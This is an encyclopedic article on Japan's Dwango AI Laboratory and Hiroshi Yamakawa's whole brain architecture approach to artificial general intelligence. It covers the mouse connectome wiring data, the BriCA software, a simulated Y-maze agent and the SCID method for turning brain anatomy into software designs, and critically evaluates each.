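# The Dwango AI Laboratory and the whole brain architecture approach to artificial general intelligence

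## The laboratory and its founding hypothesis

The Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was a small research group in Tokyo run by Dwango, the Japanese internet company behind the video-sharing site Nico Nico Douga. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a machine-learning researcher from Fujitsu Laboratories, directed it from its opening in autumn 2014 until March 2019. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve many kinds of problems, including ones its designers did not anticipate. Yamakawa and his colleagues hoped to achieve this through the whole brain architecture (WBA) approach. In outline, engineers connect machine-learning programs that each do the job of one part of the brain, following the way those parts connect in the brain.

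### From a seminar to a company laboratory

The idea is older than the laboratory. In the summer of 2013 Yamakawa began talking with Yuji Ichisugi, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and Yutaka Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo. They wanted to know whether progress in neuroscience and in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had made a brain-like AI feasible. Yamakawa recalled these talks in a 2015 Dentsu-ho interview, *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* ("What will happen when AI surpasses humanity?"). The three held their first open seminar on 19 December 2013. By October 2016 there had been sixteen, and around 200 people attended each.

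Nobuo Kawakami, Dwango's chairman, attended the third seminar. Since 2010 Dwango had staged matches between computer programs and professional players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can reuse the pieces they capture. According to Yamakawa in the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Kawakami saw that the professionals were finding it harder to win and began to think about opening an AI laboratory. After the seminar, Yamakawa received an offer to run one. He had worked from about 2007 on a neuroscience project about the intuition of professional shogi players. Yamakawa dates the laboratory's opening to October 2014, while another chronology of the period gives November.

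Yamakawa described the laboratory as a long-term investment by Dwango rather than a search for profit, and conceded that AGI was a technical goal with no direct economic benefit yet. Small teams worked on AGI. Dwango also wanted the laboratory to attract talented people and build ties with universities.

In 2015 Yamakawa and others founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a separate non-profit with Yamakawa as chairperson and Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi, of the research institute RIKEN, as his deputies. WBAI promoted the approach by running the seminars, holding hackathons and offering shared tools to anyone who wanted to take part. The laboratory supported WBAI and did development work itself, including research on how a machine might learn a child's naive understanding of physics. Yamakawa separated the two because he thought AGI should be a public good, and he told the Future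 of Life Institute that private use of the architecture could defeat that aim. He headed both organisations, however, so there was little separation between the company and the non-profit in practice.

It is unclear from the sources whether Dwango closed the laboratory, merged it into something else or kept it going after Yamakawa stepped down as director. His online profile gives March 2019 as the end of his directorship. *Activity Report for 2019* (Shimizu, 2019) lists him as director from 2014 to 2019 and records his arrival in Matsuo's research group that summer, but does not mention what became of the laboratory. Work at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2019 still carried the laboratory's name, which might suggest that it went on without him. But the conference programme's entry for Tane (2019) also lists Yamakawa under Dwango, more than two months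 after he stepped down, so the affiliations may have been out of date. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) acknowledges Dwango's support but gives no dates for it.

### The central hypothesis

Early on, the group wrote down its founding assumption, which it called the whole brain architecture central hypothesis. *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, a 2015 paper by Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues on BriCA, software for running many learning programs together, gives the full wording. The hypothesis has a neuroscience claim, that the brain works by combining learning machines, each with a well-defined function, in a fixed way. It also has an engineering claim, that people can produce a general intelligence equal to a human's or better by building artificial learning machines and combining them in the same way. The engineering claim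 could be true even if the neuroscience claim were false, but then there would be little reason to believe it.

Four of the paper's seven authors gave the laboratory as an affiliation, and they acknowledged that much remained open, including whether the brain consists of computationally independent modules. In software, a module is a component, often a trained neural network, that stands for one brain region or organ. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has some 200 million microcolumns (small vertical groups of neurons), with so many connections that random wiring would join most pairs in about two steps. This makes it look like a single interconnected network. But anatomists find distinct units at every scale, from whole organs such as the cerebellum down to the subdivisions of the hippocampus, a structure central to memory.

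The brain could be modular without each module having a function that somebody could write down as an algorithm. Perhaps only a list of every neuron and connection would capture what a region does. The hypothesis requires each part to follow one consistent principle, and requires researchers to have found it by the time they complete the architecture.

Another question is whether combining learners yields anything new. Takahashi and colleagues pointed to systems from 2014 that captioned photographs, a task neither of their two networks could have done alone, by feeding the output of an image-recognition network into a sentence-writing network. But these systems joined only two learners, and Takahashi and colleagues wanted several examples, ideally with three or more learners in a brain-like arrangement. They thought building such systems was the most realistic way to test the hypothesis and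 expected it to take decades, whereas Yamakawa was director for about four and a half years.

A builder also needs to know which machine learning method corresponds to which part of the brain. The usual pairings are the neocortex with deep networks; the basal ganglia, a cluster of structures deep in the brain, with reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning from reward; and the cerebellum with the perceptron, a simple early neural network. Yamakawa listed these pairings in 2017 and said that deep learning could partly explain about half of what the neocortex does. For the sake of argument, he put the whole project at one-third complete.

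The pairings are loose, especially for the neocortex, the organ most closely tied to intelligence. Ichisugi (2014), in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that computational models of all the main organs already existed, if in incomplete form. His model of the neocortex was a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic dependencies between variables, rather than a deep network of the usual kind. So two founders of the same seminar had different models of the neocortex in mind. Because the neocortex looks much the same throughout, with six layers, many researchers have looked for one standard computation that it repeats everywhere. Marcus (2014), in *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, observed that they had reached no consensus on what it was.

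### Why the brain might be a short cut

Yamakawa's main argument is that following the brain's layout narrows the search for a working design. If general intelligence comes from combining many computational mechanisms, the number of possible combinations is enormous. Ten modules have 90 possible one-way connections between them, which makes 2^90 wiring diagrams, or about 10^27, even before counting the options for what goes inside each module. Yamakawa accepted that a computer could in principle search such a space automatically, but in 2021 he thought the computing power was out of reach for the time being. Because the brain already has general intelligence, researchers who stay close to its layout can ignore nearly all of the space and still know that the remainder contains at least one design that works.

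His second reason came from software engineering. A programmer normally starts with a goal, splits it into functions and writes a component for each. This does not work for a general intelligence, which has no single goal to split and whose abilities arise from many interconnected things it has learned. The brain is already divided into parts, so developers do not have to derive the division from a goal.

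Yamakawa also thought that using the brain as a shared model would help people work together. Many groups had proposed architectures for AGI, and he found that combining their efforts had become increasingly difficult. The brain gives everyone the same picture of the finished system before any of the parts are ready, so a contributor who improves a model of the hippocampus, for example, knows where it will fit. He compared the brain's role to that of the three-wheeled vehicles that the makers of the 1886 Benz motor car used as their frame.

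These arguments are about efficiency, but a guarantee that one design similar to the brain's exists doesn't establish how hard it is to find, or whether there are easier designs unlike the brain. Yamakawa himself accepted that machine intelligence need not be bound by biological limits. He made the more modest claim that researchers could agree on a brain-like system as a milestone.

Yamakawa had wanted to join reinforcement learning to layered neural networks since the 1990s but had not managed to make them learn as one system. His lecture slides from early 2017, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("the whole brain architecture approach"), describe two changes that made the approach look timely in 2014. The main obstacle had been the neocortex, and deep learning had supplied a working model of it. Neuroscientists had also begun to publish connectomes, maps of the connections in a nervous system, including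 one of the mouse brain in 2014. That map was at the mesoscopic level, the scale of populations of similar neurons and the bundles of axons between them. Yamakawa believed that a map at this scale could correspond to a diagram of several hundred machine-learning modules.

Yamakawa also had a precedent in the neocognitron, an early neural network for recognising patterns. Its design was based on two features of the visual cortex, a basic unit made of two cell types and a hierarchy that repeats this unit. Later networks descended from it could recognise everyday objects. Yamakawa proposed extending this approach from vision to the whole brain, with a standard cortical module as the unit and the connectome as the plan.

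Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo (2016) wrote in *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way* that the remaining problem was generality, the ability to solve new problems by recombining knowledge already learned. Takahashi and colleagues went further in 2015, writing that deep learning had essentially solved the classic basic problems of AI. They named the frame problem (how to pick out what is relevant without searching through everything) and the symbol grounding problem (how symbols get their meaning from the world). A year earlier, *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014) had listed both among the difficulties still facing AGI. Yamakawa was an author of the 2014 and 2015 papers. The change is stronger evidence that confidence was rising quickly than that the problems had been solved.

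### Neighbouring approaches

The whole brain architecture (WBA) approach differs from whole brain emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain in a computer by simulating its physical processes. In WBA, each module has to do the job of its brain region, but its internal workings need not resemble neurons. Yamakawa did not think emulation was impossible. If neuroscientists could fully work out the processes that support thought and behaviour, and write down the basic equations, a simulation might well reproduce human-like intelligence. But they could not record activity across a whole brain in enough detail, and even with a perfect recording, they would still have to link that activity to function.

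Symbolic cognitive architectures such as SOAR and ACT-R, on the other side, also aim at a complete mind, which they model by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. Yamakawa objected that their makers had the heavy burden of designing everything themselves. Arakawa and colleagues added that the symbolic tradition had never explained how a system gets its knowledge. Yamakawa described his own approach as machine learning plus cognitive architecture, in which modules learn their content from data and are arranged as in the brain.

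### Can the brain be taken apart, and should machines copy it?

The argument about splitting goals works only if the brain has separable functional parts, a claim that is central to the hypothesis but not yet established. If the brain's abilities are as interlocked as Yamakawa said those of a general intelligence must be, copying its anatomy will not give an engineer a list of separate components.

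Sapien Labs' *Building The Brain With Modules* makes a related argument against modular brain models in general. It argues that models of different mental phenomena do not combine, even when the functions are divided among separate modules. Engineers, unlike modellers of the brain, can address this by retraining the parts together. But Takahashi and colleagues acknowledged that when one module learns, its output changes, which can cause errors in the modules that depend on it. They hoped that a staged curriculum would help, much as the lower areas of the visual cortex appear to settle first in a developing brain.

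The philosopher William Bechtel argues in *Rethinking cognitive architecture* (2023) that the brain uses many kinds of information processor and has no common architecture for all of them. That suits a plan to join different learning machines. However, many of his examples lie outside the neocortex, in the hypothalamus, the brain stem and the nuclei that release neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how other circuits behave), and the usual pairings leave out most of these.

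Yamakawa conceded that decomposing the brain's functions as if it were an artefact might not give the desired results. He defended the approach by arguing that selection shaped the brain, so its mechanisms often serve a purpose, and that computational neuroscientists already assume this whenever they derive an algorithm for a brain region. The argument supports the claim that brain parts have functions. It is weaker support for dividing those functions up by part, because selection can just as well produce parts that serve several purposes at once or spread one purpose across several parts.

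Brains evolved to help animals reproduce, under limits on energy, size and lifespan that machines do not share. In one of his slides, Yamakawa noted the objection that the brain could constrain an engineered system. He responded that the brain was valuable as a guide to integrating a large system, because engineers had little else to go on.

Ichisugi gave the better defence, based on the no free lunch theorem from learning theory. The theorem suggests that a learning algorithm does well only if it has built-in assumptions that fit its problems. Evolution had a very long time to build such assumptions about the real world into the brain, some of them general and some specific to sight, movement or language. Neuroscience can reveal these assumptions, which gives a reason to expect useful information in the brain's wiring. But as Ichisugi stressed, the argument also implies that the brain is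 specialised for the environments animals meet and is not a universal problem-solver.

Yamakawa's most general reply was that he never meant to copy the brain closely. He told the Future of Life Institute that the brain served only as a "coarse reference", and his rule was to start with the roughest model possible and add detail where necessary. This greatly weakens the complaint about evolved wiring, since engineers can drop whatever does not help, but it also weakens the argument from search. A rough sketch of the brain rules out far fewer designs than a detailed one, and when a rough model fails, its builders can always say that it needed more detail. By 2021 Yamakawa had concluded that large organs such as the neocortex and the cerebellum were too coarse a guide for recreating what the brain does, and he had settled on the mesoscopic level.

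## What the laboratory built

*Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes* (Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, 2017) describes work that began with images of mouse brains and ended with a simulated mouse in a maze. The work was based on the Whole Brain Connectomic Architecture (WBCA), the laboratory's reference model of which brain regions connect to which. Developers who follow the WBCA can replace any region with a machine-learning module, but may connect two modules only where the brain connects the corresponding regions.

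The group started with rodents because neuroscientists know a lot about their brains. Although rodents have no language, Mizutani and colleagues argued that the architecture behind higher brain functions is similar enough across species for the work to apply to humans.

### Wiring data from mice

The data came from the Allen Mouse Brain Connectivity Atlas, a public database run by the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. The atlas covered 295 brain regions and held results from 2,279 experiments. In each experiment, researchers injected a tracer into one region of a mouse's brain, let it spread along the axons and imaged the brain to see where the tracer had gone. Mizutani and colleagues selected 104 regions from the neocortex, the hippocampus, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex.

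The images consist of voxels, small cubes of brain volume, and the database records how many voxels in each region contain tracer. The group calculated the strength of each connection from this number. If an injection in region A stained 600 voxels in region B and 60 in region C, for example, the calculated connection from A to B would be ten times as strong as the one from A to C. The results for all pairs fill a table of 104 rows and columns, with 10,712 possible one-way connections between different regions.

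Faint staining can mean a thin connection or just noise, so turning this table into a wiring diagram requires a cut-off strength below which two modules stay unconnected. The paper doesn't give one. The choice matters for Yamakawa's argument from search, because a low cut-off would keep nearly every connection and rule out very few designs.

The WBCA also did not cover the whole brain. Its 104 regions leave out the hypothalamus and the cerebellum, even though Yamakawa had a machine-learning counterpart for the cerebellum. The group aimed for complete coverage of the four structures it included, which it considered the main ones for higher cognition. It planned to describe them at several levels of detail, from whole organs down to the atlas's smallest regions, so that developers could pick a level that suited their task and computers.

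### Which way the signals run

To arrange a layered network, a developer needs to know the order of the cortical areas as well as the strengths of their connections, because data enter at the bottom and each layer transforms the output of the layer below. Cortical areas often send axons to each other, so anatomists distinguish feedforward connections, which carry signals from areas near the senses to higher areas, from feedback connections, which carry signals back down. Mizutani and colleagues considered this distinction extremely important for running deep learning on the WBCA.

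They took their method from a 2014 study of the macaque monkey by Markov and colleagues, which used a measure called SLN, for supragranular labelled neurons. "Supragranular" means above the granular layer, the fourth of the neocortex's six layers. In the macaque work, researchers inject a tracer that travels backwards along axons to the cells that sent them. In each source area they count the labelled cells above and below layer 4, and calculate:

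SLN = cells above ÷ (cells above + cells below)

With 80 labelled cells above layer 4 and 20 below, SLN is 0.8, which indicates a feedforward connection. A value of 0.2 would indicate feedback.

The Allen data do not fit this definition. The Allen tracer is a virus that labels axons forward from the injection site to their endings, so the images show which layers the axons reach in the target area. SLN depends on which layers they come from in the source area. Mizutani and colleagues wrote that they measured whether the tracer moved above or below the granular layer. With these data, that measurement differs from SLN, although they called it SLN.

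Axon endings do carry information about direction, but a simple split into above and below may lose it. In a Japanese research report on feedback between cortical areas, Fumitaka Osakada writes that feedforward axons end in layer 4, while feedback axons avoid layer 4 and end in layer 1 or in layers 5 and 6. Layer 1 is above layer 4 and layers 5 and 6 are below it, so feedback axons can end on either side. If Osakada is right, the share of tracer in layer 4 would be a better guide to direction. Researchers can apply the original measure to mice if they label the source cells, as *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route* did for inputs to the primary visual, touch and motor areas. The Allen Institute has since added about 1,000 experiments that label connections by layer and cell type, which suit the question better than the data available in 2017.

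Sampling was also a problem. The group published an example analysis of 38 of the database's 40 neocortical areas. The analysis used one suitable experiment picked at random instead of averaging over several, so the result doesn't show how much the estimates vary from mouse to mouse.

The laboratory kept working on the problem. *Top-down and bottom-up classification between areas in mouse cerebral cortex* (Hayami, Negishi and colleagues, 2018) calculated both the strengths and directions of connections. The results agreed with earlier studies for connections that anatomists already knew well. This is encouraging, but a developer would most need the method for connections that nobody had studied closely.

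In *Neocortical Functional Hierarchy Estimated from Connectomic Morphology in the Mouse Brain*, Negishi, Hayami and colleagues (2019) tried another method. They described each connection by its pattern across the cortical layers and sorted the patterns with k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups similar items. It divided the connections into two groups, and the researchers drew a simplified diagram of how sensory information flows through the cortex. But k-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, so getting two does not establish that they are feedforward and feedback. The researchers called the validity of the classification "still uncertain", and two years after the first WBCA paper the laboratory still had no direction map that it considered reliable.

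### BriCA, the software that connects the modules

The laboratory ran the modules together using BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture), which it had been developing since 2015 with RIKEN and Keio University. Takahashi and colleagues considered existing robotics software but found it weak at handling modules inside modules and at staged training. Data-analysis platforms were weak at running in real time.

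A BriCA module has input ports, output ports, an internal state and an update interval. At the end of each interval, a scheduler runs the module, which copies the latest values from the output ports connected to it, computes new outputs and a new state, and then places the outputs on its own output ports. Each value is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the firing rates in a bundle of axons.

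The modules run asynchronously, so they do not have to share a clock step. Suppose a vision module updates every 10 milliseconds and a module that chooses actions updates every 50. The vision module produces five outputs for every decision, and the action module uses the newest. An output stays the same until its module runs again, so a slow module does not leave a fast one without input. Each module also keeps its results in a temporary store until it has finished, so many modules can compute at the same time without interfering with one another.

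Takahashi and colleagues calculated how fast the connections had to be. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so no part of a brain model needs a time step much shorter than a millisecond. If communication can take up 1% of that step, each message has 10 microseconds. In BriCA's first version, an empty message took about 0.1 microseconds within a single program, while systems that pass messages between separate programs typically needed tens or hundreds of microseconds. The group estimated that the whole brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 processor cores performing 10^10 each. They thought keeping delays under 10 microseconds across that many cores was conceivable on a supercomputer but rather demanding for ordinary hardware.

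For its first demonstration, the group took CITTA, a system that Yamakawa had developed in the 1990s for agents that pursue goals, and ran its decision-making part as a BriCA module in a maze based on a computer game. The maze moved on one step whenever the agent had formed its next intention, so the demonstration did little to test the asynchronous design. It also showed that BriCA, which passes only lists of numbers, could not directly handle the branching trees in which CITTA stores some of its information. Planning and language often need such trees, but the group left the conversion for later.

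The first version of BriCA could not nest modules, and developers had to write every connection in Java. By 2017 the laboratory had a separate BriCA language for describing connections, which let developers share a design whatever computer or programming language they used.

### A simulated mouse in a Y-maze

An agent also needs a body and surroundings. *A Game-Engine-Based Learning Environment Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (Nakamura and Yamakawa, 2016) presented Life in Silico (LIS), a virtual environment built on the commercial game engine Unity. LIS sends the agent its camera images and any reward it earns, and sends the agent's actions back to Unity. By the end of 2016, Google, OpenAI and the Czech company GoodAI had also released learning environments, so LIS had well-funded competition.

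Mizutani and colleagues wanted to give their agent the same tests that biologists give mice and score it on similar measures, such as the time it took to reach a goal. Their examples were the Morris water maze, in which an animal has to remember where a platform is hidden in a pool, and radial mazes with two to eight arms, which test working memory. They described a simpler task in detail, based on a 2015 experiment by Manita and colleagues on how mice sense floor texture.

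The agent starts at the foot of a Y-shaped maze and can turn left, turn right or go forward. The reward is at the end of one arm, where a wall hides it from the fork. Just before the fork, the agent crosses one of two floor textures, chosen at random with equal probability, and the texture determines which arm holds the reward. If the agent takes too many steps, it goes back to the start.

The agent has two cameras. The one on the front of its head supplies vision as an image of 227 by 227 pixels. The other points at the floor and stands in for touch. Its image is only 10 by 10 pixels because the group assumed that touch has a lower resolution than sight, and it shows texture as shades of grey from 0 for flat to 255 for fully raised. Convolutional networks, a type of neural network widely used for images, represent the visual and touch areas of the cortex and extract features from the two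 images. A module representing the basal ganglia uses these features to choose the agent's actions by Q-learning.

Q-learning is a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ is the new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

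Mizutani and colleagues give no values for these settings, so this example uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent is on the rough floor, estimates the value of turning left at 0.5, and finds a reward of 1 when it does so, the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The trial is over, so there is no next situation to add. The previous step earned no reward, but it led to a situation now worth 0.55. If the estimate for that step was 0.2, it becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.55 − 0.2), or about 0.23. Over many trials, value spreads back from the reward to the choices that lead to it.

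On the smooth floor, turning left earns no reward, so the estimate for it falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the agent can tell the floors apart, it will gradually learn to turn left on one and right on the other. Otherwise, it will mix the two cases, and its estimates for both turns will hover around 0.5.

An agent that ignores the floor therefore wins the reward about half the time, assuming that the step limit leaves no time to try both arms. To show that it has learned, an agent has to score clearly above 50%, because one that guesses will win between 40 and 60 of 100 trials about 96% of the time.

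Mizutani and colleagues report no success rate, learning curve or comparison with real mice. The later papers by Hayami and Negishi dealt with the wiring data, not the maze. The Y-maze work is therefore a design for an experiment, with no evidence that the agent could learn the task.

Even a high score would have been hard to interpret. The texture is a visible pattern of greys, so the agent might have solved the task with its forward camera and never used touch. Running the task again with the floor camera switched off would have shown whether it had. The task may also require memory, and the published design has no memory module. The texture comes before the fork, so the agent has to remember it unless it commits to a turn while still on the texture or can still see the texture from the fork.

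The paper also does not specify how the convolutional networks learn. In DeepMind's Deep Q-Network of 2015, one network both processed the image and estimated the value of each action, so errors in predicting reward trained the whole system. For that reason, Takahashi and colleagues did not count it as a modular design. When the modules are separate, the reward error reaches only the basal ganglia module, so the sensory modules need another source of training unless the developers pass the error back to them.

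### Memory, physics and hackathons

Masahiko Osawa, working with Yamakawa and Michita Imai of Keio University, built a model of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The maze agent lacked this kind of short-term memory. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn which patterns are likely in their data and whose connections run only between a visible and a hidden layer. They presented the model as a step towards a whole cognitive architecture made of such networks, whereas the Y-maze design assigned different kinds of learner to different organs. The 2016 conference programme of the Asia-Pacific Neural Network Society (APNNS) lists their talk but does not include results.

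The laboratory also worked on the standard computation that the neocortex supposedly performs. In *Towards the cortical master algorithm for whole brain architecture*, Yamakawa, Arakawa and Takahashi noted that nobody had specified what such an algorithm would have to do. They proposed a framework that defined its functions and the meaning of its inputs and outputs. Such a specification can help people build compatible modules before they agree on how the cortex works, but they would still have to find the algorithm itself.

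The research on intuitive physics followed a line of work that Josh Tenenbaum's group at MIT had begun. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the laboratory pursued it because an AI would otherwise not develop as a person does, but he gave no findings.

In 2015 Takahashi and colleagues hoped that WBAI's hackathons would produce some of the examples of combined learners that the central hypothesis needed. By 2017 the participants had a Slack group, met every other week and occasionally held small hackathons. Yamakawa described these activities as a way to build an open engineering community, and did not mention any system they had produced. The laboratory also helped with the General AI Challenge, a competition that GoodAI ran.

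### Tools and tests

Most of these outputs were tools. BriCA and LIS run whatever modules and wiring a developer chooses, so they would have been just as useful to someone who thought the central hypothesis was false. The WBCA is more closely tied to the hypothesis, but Hayami's comparison with earlier anatomy tested only whether its map of the mouse brain was accurate, and an accurate map could still be a poor plan for a machine.

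Mizutani and colleagues argued that the function of an area in the neocortex depends mainly on its particular combination of sources and targets, meaning the regions that send it signals and the regions it sends signals to. They also argued that the layers of a deep network for vision can correspond to successive visual areas. If so, connecting the modules correctly would do much to give each one its function, which an experiment could test.

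The Y-maze agent came closer to such an experiment than any other system the laboratory described. Its learners for vision, touch and action were arranged roughly like a brain, as Takahashi and colleagues had asked. But the wiring hardly matters with so few modules, because any engineer would connect the senses to the part that chooses actions, with or without a map of the mouse brain. The design also sends signals only from the senses to the action, although Manita and colleagues had called their mouse study *A Top-Down Cortical Circuit for Accurate Sensory Perception*. The group that built the agent had worked hard to tell feedback from feedforward connections, but the agent did not use feedback.

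A proper test of whether the brain's wiring helps would need many more modules and a control, such as the same modules with their connections shuffled. If the wiring helps, the unshuffled system should learn faster or solve tasks that the shuffled one cannot. Mizutani and colleagues described no such control for their agent. Outside researchers Tugsbayar, Richards and Muller later wrote software for comparing biological and non-biological connection schemes in neural networks, and reported that brain-like feedback from higher areas was useful.

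## Yamakawa's later method for turning anatomy into software designs

Designers of a system with far more modules than the Y-maze agent must work out what each module should compute and which signals it should exchange with the others. A wiring map like the WBCA doesn't contain that information. In his 2021 paper, Yamakawa gave two reasons why it is hard to supply. First, the findings are spread over a vast literature, and few people can both understand it and write the software. Second, neuroscientists have described the operating principle of only a few brain regions.

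Yamakawa dealt with the shortage of people by splitting the job. People who know neuroscience prepare a brain reference architecture (BRA), a standardised set of design data, and programmers build from it without mastering the neuroscience. To deal with the shortage of knowledge, he proposed a procedure for using a brain region's anatomy to work out what the region might compute.

### The two halves of a reference architecture

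The anatomical half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph of the brain's wiring. Its links represent bundles of axons, and its nodes, called circuits, can overlap. Circuits range from the whole visual cortex down to the uniform circuit, the smallest node, which is a population of neurons of the same type in the same region. For each uniform circuit, designers record which neurotransmitter it uses, whether it excites or inhibits its targets, and how many cells it has.

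Yamakawa stopped at this level because a neuron chemically identifies the type of cell that contacts it, so it can treat all the axons from one uniform circuit alike. He inferred that these axons together can serve as one argument in a program, a value or list of values that one component passes to another.

The BIF combines data from several species, so it does not describe any real animal's brain. It relies mainly on human data for the neocortex and often on data from rodents and other primates for other regions. Yamakawa called the mixture chimeric.

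The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), which uses a standard notation for drawing software. Each component corresponds to a circuit in the BIF, and each dependency between components corresponds to a connection. The BIF is the same whatever the brain is doing, but an HCD explains how a region performs one function, so a single circuit can have several HCDs.

### The basal ganglia as an example

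The laboratory's maze agent represented the basal ganglia with one Q-learning module, while Yamakawa's example divides them into four components. The matrix, the larger part of a structure called the striatum, maps to the component that calculates action values. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a group of dopamine-producing cells, maps to a component that calculates the temporal-difference error, and the dopamine signal maps to the error itself.

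The example uses the actor-critic form of reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, the actor chooses what to do, and one error signal corrects both. Amemori, Graybiel and Amemori (2021), in *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates*, describe the error as the difference between two successive predictions, once any reward is included:

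δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions for the current and next situations, and r and γ are the reward and discount, as in Q-learning.

Suppose a rat moves from a spot worth 0.5 to one worth 0.8 without finding food. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The positive error means the move went better than the critic predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises its prediction for the first spot from 0.5 to 0.522, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the move. If the trial then ends without food, the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and both the prediction for the second spot and the value of the last action fall.

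Amemori and colleagues place the critic in the striosomes, small compartments that wind through the matrix. The formula subtracts one of the critic's predictions and adds the other. Striosome cells can inhibit dopamine cells directly, which fits the subtraction. To account for the addition, they would also have to excite dopamine cells, which Amemori and colleagues thought possible but in need of much more study. Amemori and colleagues also assign the error calculation to the critic, whereas Yamakawa assigns it to the dopamine cells. So even in one of the best-understood cases, mapping anatomy to components is partly a matter of choice.

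### From anatomy to function in three steps

The actor-critic theory of the basal ganglia is older than the BRA, so the example illustrates the notation but doesn't test whether anyone can derive a new design. Yamakawa proposed the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method for deriving new designs.

1. Designers survey the anatomy around a region and register it as a BIF. In parallel, they decide exactly which region to study and what overall function it performs, and check that at least one component diagram could turn the region's inputs into its outputs.
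2. They break the overall function into smaller ones in as many ways as they can think of that fit the circuits and connections. Each way is a candidate HCD.
3. They reject the candidates that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

Neuroscientists usually identify a circuit's function by finding activity that tracks something observable, such as a reward or the animal's location. Yamakawa argued that this works only in some areas, because activity in most of the brain mixes many kinds of information. Anatomical data exist for almost the whole brain, so he expected SCID to apply to much more of it.

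Yamakawa named a study of path integration as the first to use the method to produce an HCD. Path integration is an animal's ability to track its position from its speed and heading, for example in the dark. Researchers had already located it in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, but not in particular cells. In *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues (2020) reviewed 77 papers and drew a diagram of the connections, marking which kinds of cell fire where. They then listed what cells would need to perform path integration and checked seven candidates: the stellate and the pyramidal cells of layer II, layers III, Va and Vb, and two neighbouring areas, the presubiculum and the parasubiculum.

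| Requirement | Candidates ruled out | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations | None | 7 |
| Sends its result to the hippocampus, where vision corrects it | Layer II pyramidal cells, layer Va | 5 |
| Receives an estimate of the animal's upcoming speed | Layer Vb, presubiculum, parasubiculum | 2 |
| Receives the corrected position back from the hippocampus | None | 2 |
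| Receives the animal's heading | None | 2 |
| Receives the animal's current speed | None, because the signal's source is unknown | 2 |

The stellate cells of layer II and the pyramidal cells of layer III remained as candidates. Fukawa and colleagues leaned towards the stellate cells, because inactivating those cells makes animals worse at learning places, but did not consider the matter settled. They proposed experiments that could help settle it, such as checking whether cells in the parasubiculum carry the animal's past position. They left for later a computer simulation to test whether either candidate could perform path integration.

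### Where the method is weak

The requirement about upcoming speed removed the most candidates, and it came from the researchers' own hypothesis. They reasoned that the estimate must come from layer III or layer Vb, then ruled out layer Vb partly because they did not expect one region to both produce and use the estimate. Without this requirement, five candidates would have remained, and the next requirement would not have removed any of them because all five receive input from the hippocampus, directly or indirectly.

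The study also depended heavily on grid cells and speed cells, whose activity tracks something observable. Yamakawa said that most of the brain lacks such clues. The case therefore shows that SCID can narrow the options in a well-studied region, but not how well it would work where only the anatomy is known. In 2021 Yamakawa reported that researchers were applying it to harder cases, including imagination and the claustrum, a region deep in the brain.

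Fukawa and colleagues' review also raises a problem for the uniform circuit, because only about 40% of the stellate cells are grid cells. If cells of one type in one region carry different kinds of information, a designer cannot treat them as a single argument. Dividing the cells into finer types might solve the problem, but designers would need more detailed anatomical data than they have.

Another weakness is that the designers choose the overall function before decomposing it. A successful decomposition shows that the anatomy could perform that function, but the same wiring might perform a different one. This is a bigger problem for regions whose purpose is poorly understood than for the entorhinal cortex, which earlier experiments had already tied to path integration.

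The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) partly addresses this by having designers record separately what a circuit can do and what they need it to do. For example, two groups of neurons that inhibit each other can act as a switch in any larger system, while "choosing an action" is a purpose that a designer assigns to the switch. Recording the two separately makes the assumption easy to see but does not test it.

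Yamakawa proposed registering every HCD that passes inspection, including rival designs, because neuroscientists often hold contradictory hypotheses that nobody can yet rule out. For anatomical entries, inspectors check whether the item is new and has support in the scientific literature, normally at least one peer-reviewed article. For an HCD, they check whether the components would achieve the overall function and whether their structure and behaviour match the BIF.

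In its guide, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative goes further and treats a single surviving HCD as a possible sign that the designers have not listed enough alternatives. It reasons that the design that looks best for one region may not fit the neighbouring regions, which would leave a team with only one candidate without an alternative.

This is sensible scientific practice, but it leaves more designs to choose from, and the reason for following the brain was to narrow that choice. If 20 regions each kept two designs, the whole system would have 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. Combining regions would eliminate some of these, because neighbouring designs must exchange compatible signals. But the guide also lets designers add a "makeshift" uniform circuit when they need a circuit and cannot find anatomical support for it, which widens the choice again.

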